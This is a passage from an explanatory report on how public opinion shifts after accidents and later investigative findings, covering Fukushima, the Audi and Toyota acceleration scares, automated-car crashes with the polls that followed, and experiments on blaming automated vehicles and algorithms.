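Latré and colleagues also tested why some countries reacted more strongly than others. An earlier analysis of the same poll had found that support for nuclear power fell more in countries farther from Japan. Their own model, which accounted for people being grouped within countries, showed that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. But the effect of distance disappeared when they excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, and the larger fall in countries that were building reactors depended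 on including China and Russia. Press freedom and a country's own reliance on nuclear power did not explain the size of the fall. These results give little support to the theory that media systems and national interests determine how far an accident amplifies fear. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* used opinion data from 1996 to 2016 for at least 23 countries. It also found that a model of this type, which treats the accident as a cause with a predictable effect, explained little about shifts in opinion beyond the role of nuclear dependence.

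The worldwide poll ended on 10 April 2011, so it can't show how long the change lasted. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, before the accident, and again in March and October 2011. Among the 463 people who answered all three surveys, the accident reduced acceptance of nuclear power. Trust shaped how they judged its risks and benefits both before and just after the accident, which fits the earlier evidence that people read such news through the opinions they already hold.

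*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) used a separate telephone panel that covered a longer period, comparing answers from about 15 months before the accident with answers from about 20 months after it. Some people who had supported nuclear power were now opposed or undecided. By the second interview the accident had long since left the news, but Switzerland had been debating its reactors in the meantime, so the two interviews cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of the debate. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* reports that, less than a year after the accident, Swiss media were again covering the benefits of nuclear energy about as much as before, while still paying close attention to its dangers.

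Britain reacted very differently. Poortinga (2014) concluded that any effect there had gone within months, and that opposition to nuclear power fell after the accident. He cited the columnist George Monbiot, who announced that Fukushima had turned him from neutral to supportive. Monbiot reasoned that a badly designed old plant had suffered a huge earthquake and tsunami, and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation. Americans had divided over Three Mile Island in the same way, some concluding that the safety systems had worked and others that luck had prevented a catastrophe. *Reconciling nuclear risk* describes British supporters, like those in France and Sweden, as having taken in the news without changing their view.

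Monbiot's reasoning did not depend on an investigation, and the formal health findings came much later. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation reported no documented harm to the health of Fukushima residents that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure. The evacuation did kill people, mostly elderly or ill. Around the same time, ten years after the accident, surveys by Japan's environment ministry found that about four in ten people nationally still thought the radiation was likely to affect the health of later generations in Fukushima, a belief that the committee's evidence contradicts. Without a survey from before 2011, it is hard to say how much of that belief the accident created. Many Japanese people may already have expected radiation to harm descendants because of what they had heard about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

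### Nuclear power in the polls of 2026

American support has since recovered. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 39% in 2021 and the highest figure since Gallup first asked in 2013. A 53% majority still opposed building a nuclear plant in their area, down from 63% in 2001. Gallup did not ask the local question between 2007 and 2026, so its figures do not show how Fukushima affected local opposition.

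In a longer series of polls, Gallup asks whether people favour using nuclear energy as a source of electricity. In Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, 61% favoured it in March 2025, against a record 62% in 2010. Accidents do not explain the changes between those years well. Supporters still outnumbered opponents from 2011 to 2015, just after Fukushima. The only majority against nuclear energy came in 2016, when there had been no new accident but petrol was cheap. Support began to rise again after 2022, and Gallup suggested that high inflation since 2021 may have contributed. Gallup inferred the link to prices from the timing and did not test it, but neither the accidents nor the official findings match the timing any better.

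This series also seems to contradict Rosa, but the questions differ. In 1994, 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, and in 1999, 60% opposed building more plants. Someone can accept existing reactors without wanting new ones.

The newest survey, ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), questioned 1,133 people and found that worries about health, safety and waste had generally eased since 2018, while cost remained a main concern. It also found that 81% thought it important to use nuclear energy together with wind and solar to help provide affordable electricity. Mentioning wind, solar and affordable power in the question encourages agreement, so the easing of safety worries is the more useful result. Those worries eased during years of rising electricity demand and interest in new reactor types, decades after the investigations of Three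 Mile Island and Chernobyl had ended.

### The Audi 5000

Pollsters rarely ask about a particular car, but the prices buyers will pay for it reflect their opinion of it. In the mid-1980s, drivers of the Audi 5000, a German luxury saloon, reported that it shot forward or backward when they shifted out of "park" and that the brakes did nothing. Audi initially told owners that they were pressing the accelerator by mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Defect’ Flap Driving Audi Buyers Away* (1986) quoted a General Motors official who thought this was a terrible thing to tell well-educated, well-paid customers, even if it was true. Some owners formed the Audi Victims Network, New York's attorney general called for a federal investigation and a recall, and in November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the story nationally.

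By the end of that year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had 561 complaints covering about 230,000 cars, with 228 reported injuries and four reported deaths. Audi's sales for the year to date were 17.3% lower than in 1985. Some owners accepted about half of the car's earlier trade-in value to get rid of it.

In January 1989 the government published its findings in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989). The study covered ten models from several makers and concluded that where a car showed no malfunction, the driver had most probably pressed the wrong pedal. It found no way for brakes to fail and then recover without leaving evidence. It did not entirely clear Audi. A fault in the idle-speed control system could make some Audi 5000s surge for up to two seconds, too weakly to cause a runaway but enough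 to startle a driver into a mistake. The cars with the most complaints also had pedals placed close together or shaped so that a foot could press both.

Experiments supported the idea that sober drivers make this error. In one, researchers made an Audi idle too fast without warning, and one of 32 drivers hit the accelerator instead of the brake. In two others that used deliberate surges, two of 130 drivers and one of 169 made the same mistake. Audi had also been installing shift-locks since 1986, which force the driver to press the brake before shifting out of "park". Cars with a shift-lock had complaint rates about 60% lower than the same model without one. The device doesn't affect the engine, so a fall that large suggests that driver error caused many of the complaints. Some of the fall may instead have come from owners who believed Audi had repaired their car and stopped blaming it.

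Pollard and Sussman also noticed that complaints peaked when network television discussed the problem. They reasoned that many people who press the wrong pedal normally realise their mistake and don't complain, but some may blame the car once the news has suggested a hidden defect. This is a form of social amplification that investigators can count. It distorts the evidence as well as the public mood, because the complaints that made the danger look serious were partly a product of the coverage.

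Customers did not return quickly after the finding. Audi's US sales fell from almost 75,000 in 1985 to little more than 12,000 in 1991, according to GoAuto (2010). That was about a sixth of their peak, two years after the government had blamed the pedals. AutoSpies reports that sales did not match the 1985 figure until 2000. CBS did not retract its story either. The Truth About Cars' *The Best Of TTAC* (2010) recalled that the network called the government's report "an opinion", even though an expert had rigged the car that the programme showed surging.

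The scare does not explain the whole collapse. The Japanese luxury brand Lexus arrived in the United States in 1989 and competed for the same buyers. A WardsAuto article on Audi's revival also described cars that repeatedly stranded their owners and rumours that the company would leave the country. It credited the eventual recovery to better quality, four-wheel drive and good engines, and did not mention the investigators. If that is right, Audi recovered its reputation by building different cars, and the verdict on the old ones had little effect.

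Used-car prices give a cleaner estimate, because researchers can compare them with the prices of similar cars not suspected of a defect. *Toyota Recalls Made No Dent On Their Brand* (2012), an NC State summary of research by its economist Robert Hammond, reports that used Audi prices fell by more than 16% relative to comparable cars over six months. Even these prices measure more than fear, because a buyer who was sure the Audi was safe would still pay less for it, knowing that the next buyer might not be sure.

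The distrust also reached Audis that nobody had complained about. In the 1986 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, one dealer said that bad publicity was turning customers away from the whole brand. Another said that people still came in for the Audi 4000 and the Quattro but would not look at the 5000, and that the publicity was nevertheless hurting sales of all Audis. Sullivan (1990), in *Measuring Image Spillovers in Umbrella-Branded Products*, also found in market data that the 5000's troubles reduced demand for other Audi models.

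People still dispute the cause. Thirty-six years after the government's report, Belt (2025) argues in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* that the government was wrong.

### Toyota

Toyota faced the same accusation on a larger scale. In August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus crashed at high speed near San Diego, killing four people, and news programmes played the emergency call one of them had made from the car. Toyota later recalled more than nine million vehicles worldwide, first over floor mats that could trap the accelerator and then over pedals that could stick. Critics suspected the electronic throttle.

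Hammond (2013), in *Sudden Unintended Used-Price Deceleration*, found that the resale prices of recalled Toyotas fell by less than 2% compared with other manufacturers' cars, which was within the margin of error. The dip did not last beyond December 2009, and it did not return in early 2010, when Toyota stopped selling eight models and its president testified before Congress. The study of the electronics that the US government commissioned from NASA engineers cannot explain the recovery, because it was published on 8 February 2011, more than a year after prices had levelled out.

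Hammond thought the two companies differed in how well established their reputations were, not simply in being known for quality, which Audi was too. This is plausible, but comparing two companies' scares more than twenty years apart can't rule out other explanations. Audi had publicly blamed its customers, and a popular television programme then sided with them. Toyota's owners also had an ordinary explanation early on, in floor mats and sticking pedals, along with a repair.

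NASA's engineers found no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide, but noted that this did not prove that none existed. NHTSA concluded that drivers pressing the wrong pedal could explain many of the claims. Within months, the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies published a long critique of both agencies' work, *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

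The Toyota finding was not wholly independent of the Audi one, which is one reason for caution. A National Academies review of how NHTSA handles complaints described the agency sorting them by signs of pedal misapplication taken from Pollard and Sussman's 1989 report. This saves investigators time if the report was right, but if it missed an electronic cause, the same criteria would tend to classify new cases of it as driver error.

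In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury gave drivers a reason to suspect Toyota's electronics again. Jean Bookout had been driving a 2005 Camry in 2007 when it sped out of control and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. A software expert testified that defects in the throttle control code could have caused the crash. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. The verdict did not overturn NASA's study, since jurors had only to decide which account of one crash was more probable.

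Toyota's resale prices after the verdict would have been a good test of whether buyers respond to findings, but Hammond's paper appeared early that year, so his data end before the verdict.

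## What did crashes of automated cars do to opinion?

Drivers who distrusted the Audi 5000 suspected a hidden fault in a car they were steering themselves. In an automated car, software does some or all of the driving, so a crash can make people distrust the technology as a whole, not just one model. The polling record is also better, because pollsters were asking Americans about self-driving cars before the first widely reported death. Investigators have since published findings that cleared the car, blamed it, or partly blamed it.

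### The Florida crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The news broke on 30 June, a few weeks after the consultancy AlixPartners had surveyed Americans about self-driving cars. AlixPartners repeated the survey in mid-July with more than 1,500 people. Fortune (2016) reported that interest in self-driving had dropped about three points, while awareness of the technology had risen about ten, to between 81% and 85%. Awareness clearly rose, but the fall in interest may not be real, because chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.6 points if both surveys were the same size.

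The Boston Consulting Group also surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China that July and found no significant change from the previous year. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car fell slightly among Americans and Germans and rose from 75% to 81% among the Chinese.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. In September the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation, but it added that Tesla's design had allowed this overreliance.

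By then the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motor clubs, was regularly asking people whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2016, before the crash, 75% said yes, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported a figure of 78% a year later, which AAA described as no change. The figure had dropped to 63% by December 2017, the same year that the NTSB criticised Tesla's design. Some people may have heard only NHTSA's verdict, but it is at least as likely that most people heard neither agency's.

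### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

In the first official account, the day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or the car was driving, and that Uber was probably not at fault. On 21 March the police released video from the car that seemed to support her, because Herzberg appears out of the darkness just before the impact. But the video also shows Vasquez looking down, and critics pointed out that the car's laser sensors work in the dark.

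In a preliminary report on 24 May, the NTSB said the car's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. 1.3 seconds before the impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the system had no way to alert Vasquez. In June the police released records indicating that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

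On 19 November 2019, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient oversight by Arizona. It also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People could cite the report to blame either a careless employee or the company.

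Opinion of self-driving cars worsened despite what the police chief had said. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compared a poll of 2,201 adults in mid-January with one of 2,202 adults from 29 March to 1 April. The share calling self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, and the share calling them safer fell from 33% to 27%. The net rating (safer minus less safe) therefore fell 20 points, from −3 to −23. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about five points.

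AAA found a smaller rise in a telephone survey of 1,014 people from 5 to 8 April. According to Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018), 73% said they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up 10 points from 63% in December. The margin of error on the difference is a little under six points. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) compares this rise with the earlier fall from 78%. Two-thirds of the 2017 improvement was lost within four months.

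The size of AAA's rise depends heavily on the December figure of 63%, the outlier among the first five readings in the series (75%, 78%, 63%, 73% and 71%). If that poll drew an unusually relaxed sample, part of the increase in April was a return to normal. Chance is unlikely to explain all of it, though, because Morning Consult asked a different question and found a large change over almost the same months.

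Neither poll can isolate the effect of the Uber crash, because a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, on 23 March and killed its driver. In Morning Consult's later poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. If the whole 14-point rise in "less safe" came from people who had heard about the Uber crash, the share of them giving that answer must have risen by about 23 points.

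Young adults reacted most. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) found that 64% of Millennials were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 49% a few months earlier. They had been the most willing to accept the technology, so their support had further to fall. The Dutch panel after Chernobyl also found that supporters of nuclear power had less stable views than opponents.

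AAA also found that 63% of adults would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. This fear may be one reason the Tempe crash moved opinion more than the Florida crash had. Brown had bought his Tesla and switched on Autopilot, but Herzberg had not chosen to be exposed to a self-driving car. Psychometric researchers associate involuntary exposure with dread. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Tempe crash was also captured on video, a second death followed within a week, and news spread faster.

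The largest figure comes from social media. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) used sentiment analysis software to score the emotional tone of more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. The share of negative tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%. The share rose less for tweets about Uber, the company testing the technology, from 19% to 30%.

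A tweet that reports a fatal crash contains words such as "killed", so software is likely to score it as negative whatever its writer thinks of the technology. People who tweet are also not a representative sample of the public. The 32-point rise is good evidence that the subject of conversation changed, but much weaker evidence of how many people changed their minds. The study also ended long before the NTSB published anything.

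### What happened around the NTSB's report

AAA next surveyed 1,008 adults by telephone in January 2019, and *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (AAA, 2019) reported that 71% were afraid. Much of the evidence against Uber had come out since April, and fear had neither risen further nor returned to 63%. Greg Brannon of AAA suggested that people might have been paying closer attention to incidents, or might simply have feared the unknown (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019). AAA did not test either explanation.

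The table shows AAA's surveys with the main events and findings between them.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | (Start of the series) |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Tesla death in Florida |
| December 2017 | 63% | NTSB findings on Florida |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths |
| January 2019 | 71% | NTSB preliminary report on Tempe |
| January 2020 | About 60%, by a new method | NTSB probable cause for Tempe |
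| 2021 | 54% | NTSB findings on Mountain View |
| 2022 | 55% | Crash in Spring, Texas |
| January 2023 | 68% | First federal figures on crashes involving driver assistance |
| January 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash in San Francisco |
| January 2025 | About 60% | Law firm's report on Cruise |

Fear dropped 11 points just after the NTSB put the main blame for the Tempe crash on a human, but the drop may reflect a change in AAA's survey method. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) surveyed a panel of 1,301 adults, mostly online, and AAA warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. The share who were unsure rose from 7% in April 2018 to 28%, probably because people can see that option on a screen. The share who would trust a self-driving car also fell, from 20% to 12%.

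Among people who gave a definite answer, fear rose from about 78% in April 2018 to about 83%. The two polls support neither the claim that the NTSB's report calmed people nor the claim that it alarmed them. The polling method changed between them, and even if it hadn't, polls of this size would have missed any effect smaller than about six points.

A second series, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's annual summer survey of the public, has no such break at that point. The foundation's report *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* covers the years on both sides of the NTSB's finding. In August 2020, *Americans Becoming More Leery of Autonomous Technologies* (Bellon, 2020) reported AAA findings that Americans were becoming less comfortable with driverless transport. A reassuring NTSB report would have the opposite effect. But the pandemic had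 begun since the NTSB's finding and may have affected how people felt about sharing any vehicle.

The change of method does not affect comparisons between the later surveys. Engram reports in *Would You Get in a Self-Driving Car?* that fear was 54% in 2021 and 55% in 2022. The false report that nobody had been driving in the Spring crash appeared between the two surveys and had no visible effect.

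Then fear jumped to 68% in January 2023, the largest rise in the series, although no single crash as famous as Tempe preceded it. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* (2023) quoted Brannon as saying that AAA had not expected such a fall in trust, though he was not entirely surprised, given the number of prominent crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing systems. Some of the fear may also have come from news about AI after ChatGPT's release six weeks earlier, but nobody has separated that effect from the effect of the crashes.

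### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman at a junction in San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise at first focused publicly on the hit-and-run driver and said its own car had braked hard to lessen the impact. The video it showed reporters ended before the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and said the company had not told officials about the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Cruise disputed this.

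Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Later that year, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

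The Cruise crash is therefore a case where later findings made the incident look worse. It also involved concealment, which should be especially harmful to trust if Slovic's findings about nuclear plants apply to cars.

The national polls show no such harm. AAA interviewed people from 11 to 16 January 2024, after the suspension and before the law firm's report. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reported that 66% were afraid, compared with 68% a year earlier. The article's subheading attributed public concern to recent incidents, but fear was already that high nine months before the crash.

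Perhaps nearly everyone whom a robotaxi crash could frighten was already afraid, since only 9% of drivers said in 2023 that they would trust a self-driving car (AAA, 2023). Or the crash may have kept fear from falling. The next survey fits that idea only loosely. In January 2025, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reported that six in ten drivers were afraid and that trust had risen from 9% to 13%. The law firm's findings and the false report were public by then, so drivers grew slightly less worried as more damaging facts about Cruise came out.

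San Franciscans may have reacted more strongly than the country as a whole. AAA's survey could not have detected this, because a national sample of about 1,000 drivers includes only a few people from any one city.

### Waymo and the polls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project, has become the most visible operator since Cruise closed. It has had several smaller incidents rather than one defining crash. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 23 January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

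About four weeks later, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reported that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be not at all comfortable. A separate survey of 1,280 people in Los Angeles County, which includes Santa Monica, began that same month. Most were sceptical about safety and only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Neither survey has an earlier reading for comparison, so they can't show whether the accident changed opinion. In July 2025, before the accident, 56% of American adults already said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi, according to Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025).

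The longest consistent record of these years is the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). The Foundation asked about 2,000 people the same questions each summer, after showing them a video explaining the levels of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible, as with Autopilot. At Level 4, it drives itself under some conditions, and at Level 5 it does so anywhere.

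Trust in Level 2 rose over the six years, and trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis, buses and privately owned cars also declined, while comfort with fully automated trains rose. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very concerned about malfunctions at Level 5, compared with 47% at Level 2.

The Foundation suggested that news of robotaxis passing school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns had added to these doubts. That is plausible, but the survey had no question about what people had seen. Crashes also seem unlikely to drive the trend, because trust in Level 2 systems rose even though drivers using them have died in several of the most famous crashes, including those in Florida and Mountain View. Millions of people have driven cars with such systems since 2019 without an accident, and their own experience may have influenced them more than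 the news did.

The survey also includes a small panel of 316 drivers who answered in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Combining the Foundation's figures for each starting preference shows that about 35% moved towards less automation, 23% moved towards more, and the rest did not change. Those who first preferred no automation often moved up to Level 2, and most of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5 moved down. Some of this movement means little because people at either end of a scale can move only one way. But the net shift away from full automation is larger than chance would normally produce in a group this size.

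Opinion is more favourable where the cars are common. A San Francisco Chronicle poll, which Mass Transit republished, found that 42% of 1,077 registered voters in the city considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed views. The Cruise crash happened in San Francisco, where robotaxis had also blocked emergency vehicles. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, also found more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates.

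Having ridden in a driverless car predicts comfort even better. In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in one were extremely or very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of those who had not. A survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center also found that having ridden in one was the strongest predictor of comfort. But people who already like the idea are more likely to ride, so these comparisons exaggerate the effect of riding. Los Angeles shows that having the cars nearby is not enough to make people comfortable with them.

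The most recent polls are mixed. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' general impression of the company fell during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose. Someone may think less of Waymo after a school-bus story and still want a cheap ride home. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) described Americans as warming to the cars. The next month, YouGov's eight-country study *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of people in Britain were uneasy about them.

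### Blame for a car that did nothing wrong

Experimenters can tell people for certain who caused a crash and then measure their reactions, which polls about real crashes can't do. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues described accidents in which one vehicle was at fault and the other was not, and varied whether the innocent vehicle was automated or had a human driver. Across three experiments, people held the maker of an innocent automated car more liable for the damage than either the maker of an ordinary car or an innocent human driver.

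De Freitas and colleagues traced this to attention. An automated car is unusual, so people notice it even when another driver caused the crash. They then imagine what the car could have done differently, such as braking sooner or swerving, and it seems to have failed to prevent the accident. Few people imagine such alternatives for an ordinary driver with the right of way.

Waymo's statement about Santa Monica is an example of how a company might answer this. Waymo said that the child had run into the road, and also claimed that a careful human would have done worse. That addresses the alternative people are likely to imagine, but they can still reply that a machine with sensors all round it should not have hit the child at all.

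*Machines versus humans* (Liu, Du and Xu, 2019) reports five experiments in which 1,267 participants in total read short descriptions of crashes. They rated a crash as more severe if it involved a self-driving car than if it involved a conventional one. The difference appeared for injuries and for deaths, and also when somebody else had caused the crash. Liu and colleagues favoured the explanation that people already feel more negative about self-driving cars, and that this feeling affects their reaction to the accident.

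Participants in these experiments learned the cause of the crash at the start, so they never had to revise a first impression. Any blame they still placed on the car came despite a clear statement that it was not at fault. After a real crash, the press may have spent months suggesting that the car was at fault, so a report clearing it probably has more to overcome.

The descriptions were also short and hypothetical. People may be more careful on a real jury, where lawyers on both sides explain the rules of liability.

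### Dividing blame between driver and machine

In most of the crashes that drew national attention, a human was supposed to be supervising. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studied this arrangement with hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who was in control, and a secondary driver, who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

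When a human and a machine shared control of a car and only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, such as the machine driving towards a pedestrian and the human failing to intervene, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public might underreact to faulty software in cars with shared control, and that leaving safety standards to juries could let manufacturers off too lightly.

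Tempe was a case of this kind, since the software failed to recognise Herzberg in time and Vasquez failed to look up. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome matches the pattern in the experiment, although the prosecutors were applying the law rather than giving their own opinions.

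A jury in Miami reached a similar judgment in August 2025. A Tesla on Autopilot had run through a junction in Key Largo in 2019 and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for his phone. The jurors assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, but they still awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

These results seem to contradict those of De Freitas and colleagues, but the participants judged different kinds of crash. Awad's participants divided blame between a machine and a person in the same car who had both made mistakes. De Freitas's participants judged a car that had made no mistake in a collision with another car. A careless supervisor draws blame away from the machine, but without a supervisor, nobody else in the car can be blamed. As companies remove human supervisors, their software should lose the protection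 from blame that Uber's had in Tempe.

A person can blame Vasquez for Herzberg's death and still conclude that self-driving cars are dangerous, because relying on a human supervisor who may get bored is a predictable weakness of the system. The rise in fear after Tempe is therefore compatible with participants' leniency towards machines in the experiment.

### From one system to all the others

The reaction to the 2018 Tempe crash extended beyond Uber. Amitai Bin-Nun, whose organisation supported the development of self-driving cars, complained to Morning Consult that in the public's view Uber's test car and Tesla's driver assistance were "all often just lumped together". Uber was testing a prototype with a paid supervisor, while Tesla was selling a feature to ordinary drivers.

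Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people generalize more from an AI's error than from a person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies (their plans were published before they collected the data) with 3,724 participants in total. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person had made an error in a government service, such as deciding who receives benefits, and then judged how likely another algorithm or another person was to fail.

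People generalised the failure more widely when an algorithm was responsible. Longoni and colleagues attributed this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans, and so being readier to judge other algorithms by one algorithm's failure than other officials by one official's carelessness. General dislike of algorithms did not explain the result.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a more limited difference. In their first experiment, 720 participants thought worse of a chatbot or human assistant after it behaved immorally, and also of the whole group it belonged to. The effect on the group was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots.

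The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant a name and described it as either an AI or a human. The spillover to other humans disappeared, but the spillover to other AIs remained. The name apparently led participants to see the human assistant as an individual, but not the AI. Manoli and colleagues thought people might see AIs as more alike because AIs are outside the human group.

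None of these experiments involved cars, and a chatbot's bad conduct differs from a fatal crash. They also measured opinions within minutes. The AAA Foundation's figures suggest that spillover between automated vehicles is limited over a longer period, since drivers came to trust Level 2 more and Levels 4 and 5 less. If drivers had thought of all self-driving cars as one thing, their trust in all three levels would have moved in the same direction.

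### Why clearing the car may change little

If investigators find that another driver started an accident, that finding will not change the minds of people who believe the automated car should have prevented it. A report on one car also doesn't show how safe the others are.

Spillover could in principle also improve the reputation of other automated cars when one is cleared of blame. Longoni's and Manoli's teams studied failures and did not set out to test this. The asymmetry principle suggests that any improvement would be smaller than the damage.

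An exonerating report may also reassure people about a kind of car that won't be sold to them. Blaming Vasquez, the safety driver, for the Tempe crash was little comfort to someone wondering about a driverless taxi, which depends entirely on its software to notice pedestrians. The conclusion that a supervised car needed a better supervisor is even an argument against removing the supervisor.

Most Americans were also afraid of automated cars before any of these crashes, so a correction can remove only the small amount of fear that the crashes added. AAA found that 75% were afraid in early 2016 and 73% two years later, after the Tempe and Mountain View deaths. People who were already afraid had no reason to change their minds when the NTSB explained what had happened in Tempe.

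Some results suggest that people consider the cause of a crash when assigning blame. Participants in Awad's experiment blamed whichever driver had made the only mistake, so a finding that the machine had worked properly should lead people to blame it less. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed both automated cars and human drivers less for mistakes in harder situations, though they blamed the automated cars more overall. If an investigation shows that any driver would have struggled, people will therefore probably blame the automated car less, though still more than they would blame a human driver.

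## Do people change their minds when the cause is corrected?

In the blame experiments, participants knew from the start who had caused each crash, but people who follow a real accident usually hear one cause first and may hear a different one much later. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have studied how people handle that change, mostly with invented news stories in which an early report turns out to be wrong. Most readers notice and remember the correction, but many still use the old cause when they explain the event, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Averaged over many studies, the effect is much smaller than the early experiments suggested, and it does not mean that corrections fail.

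### The warehouse fire

The classic experiments use a story about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow introduced it in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted it to find out when readers make mistakes. They gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of 13 short messages, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The correction, that the closet had been empty, came in the next message for one group and in the twelfth for the other. The control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

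Afterwards the students wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the story and ten that required inference, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two questions checked whether they had noticed any correction. A coder who did not know each student's group counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

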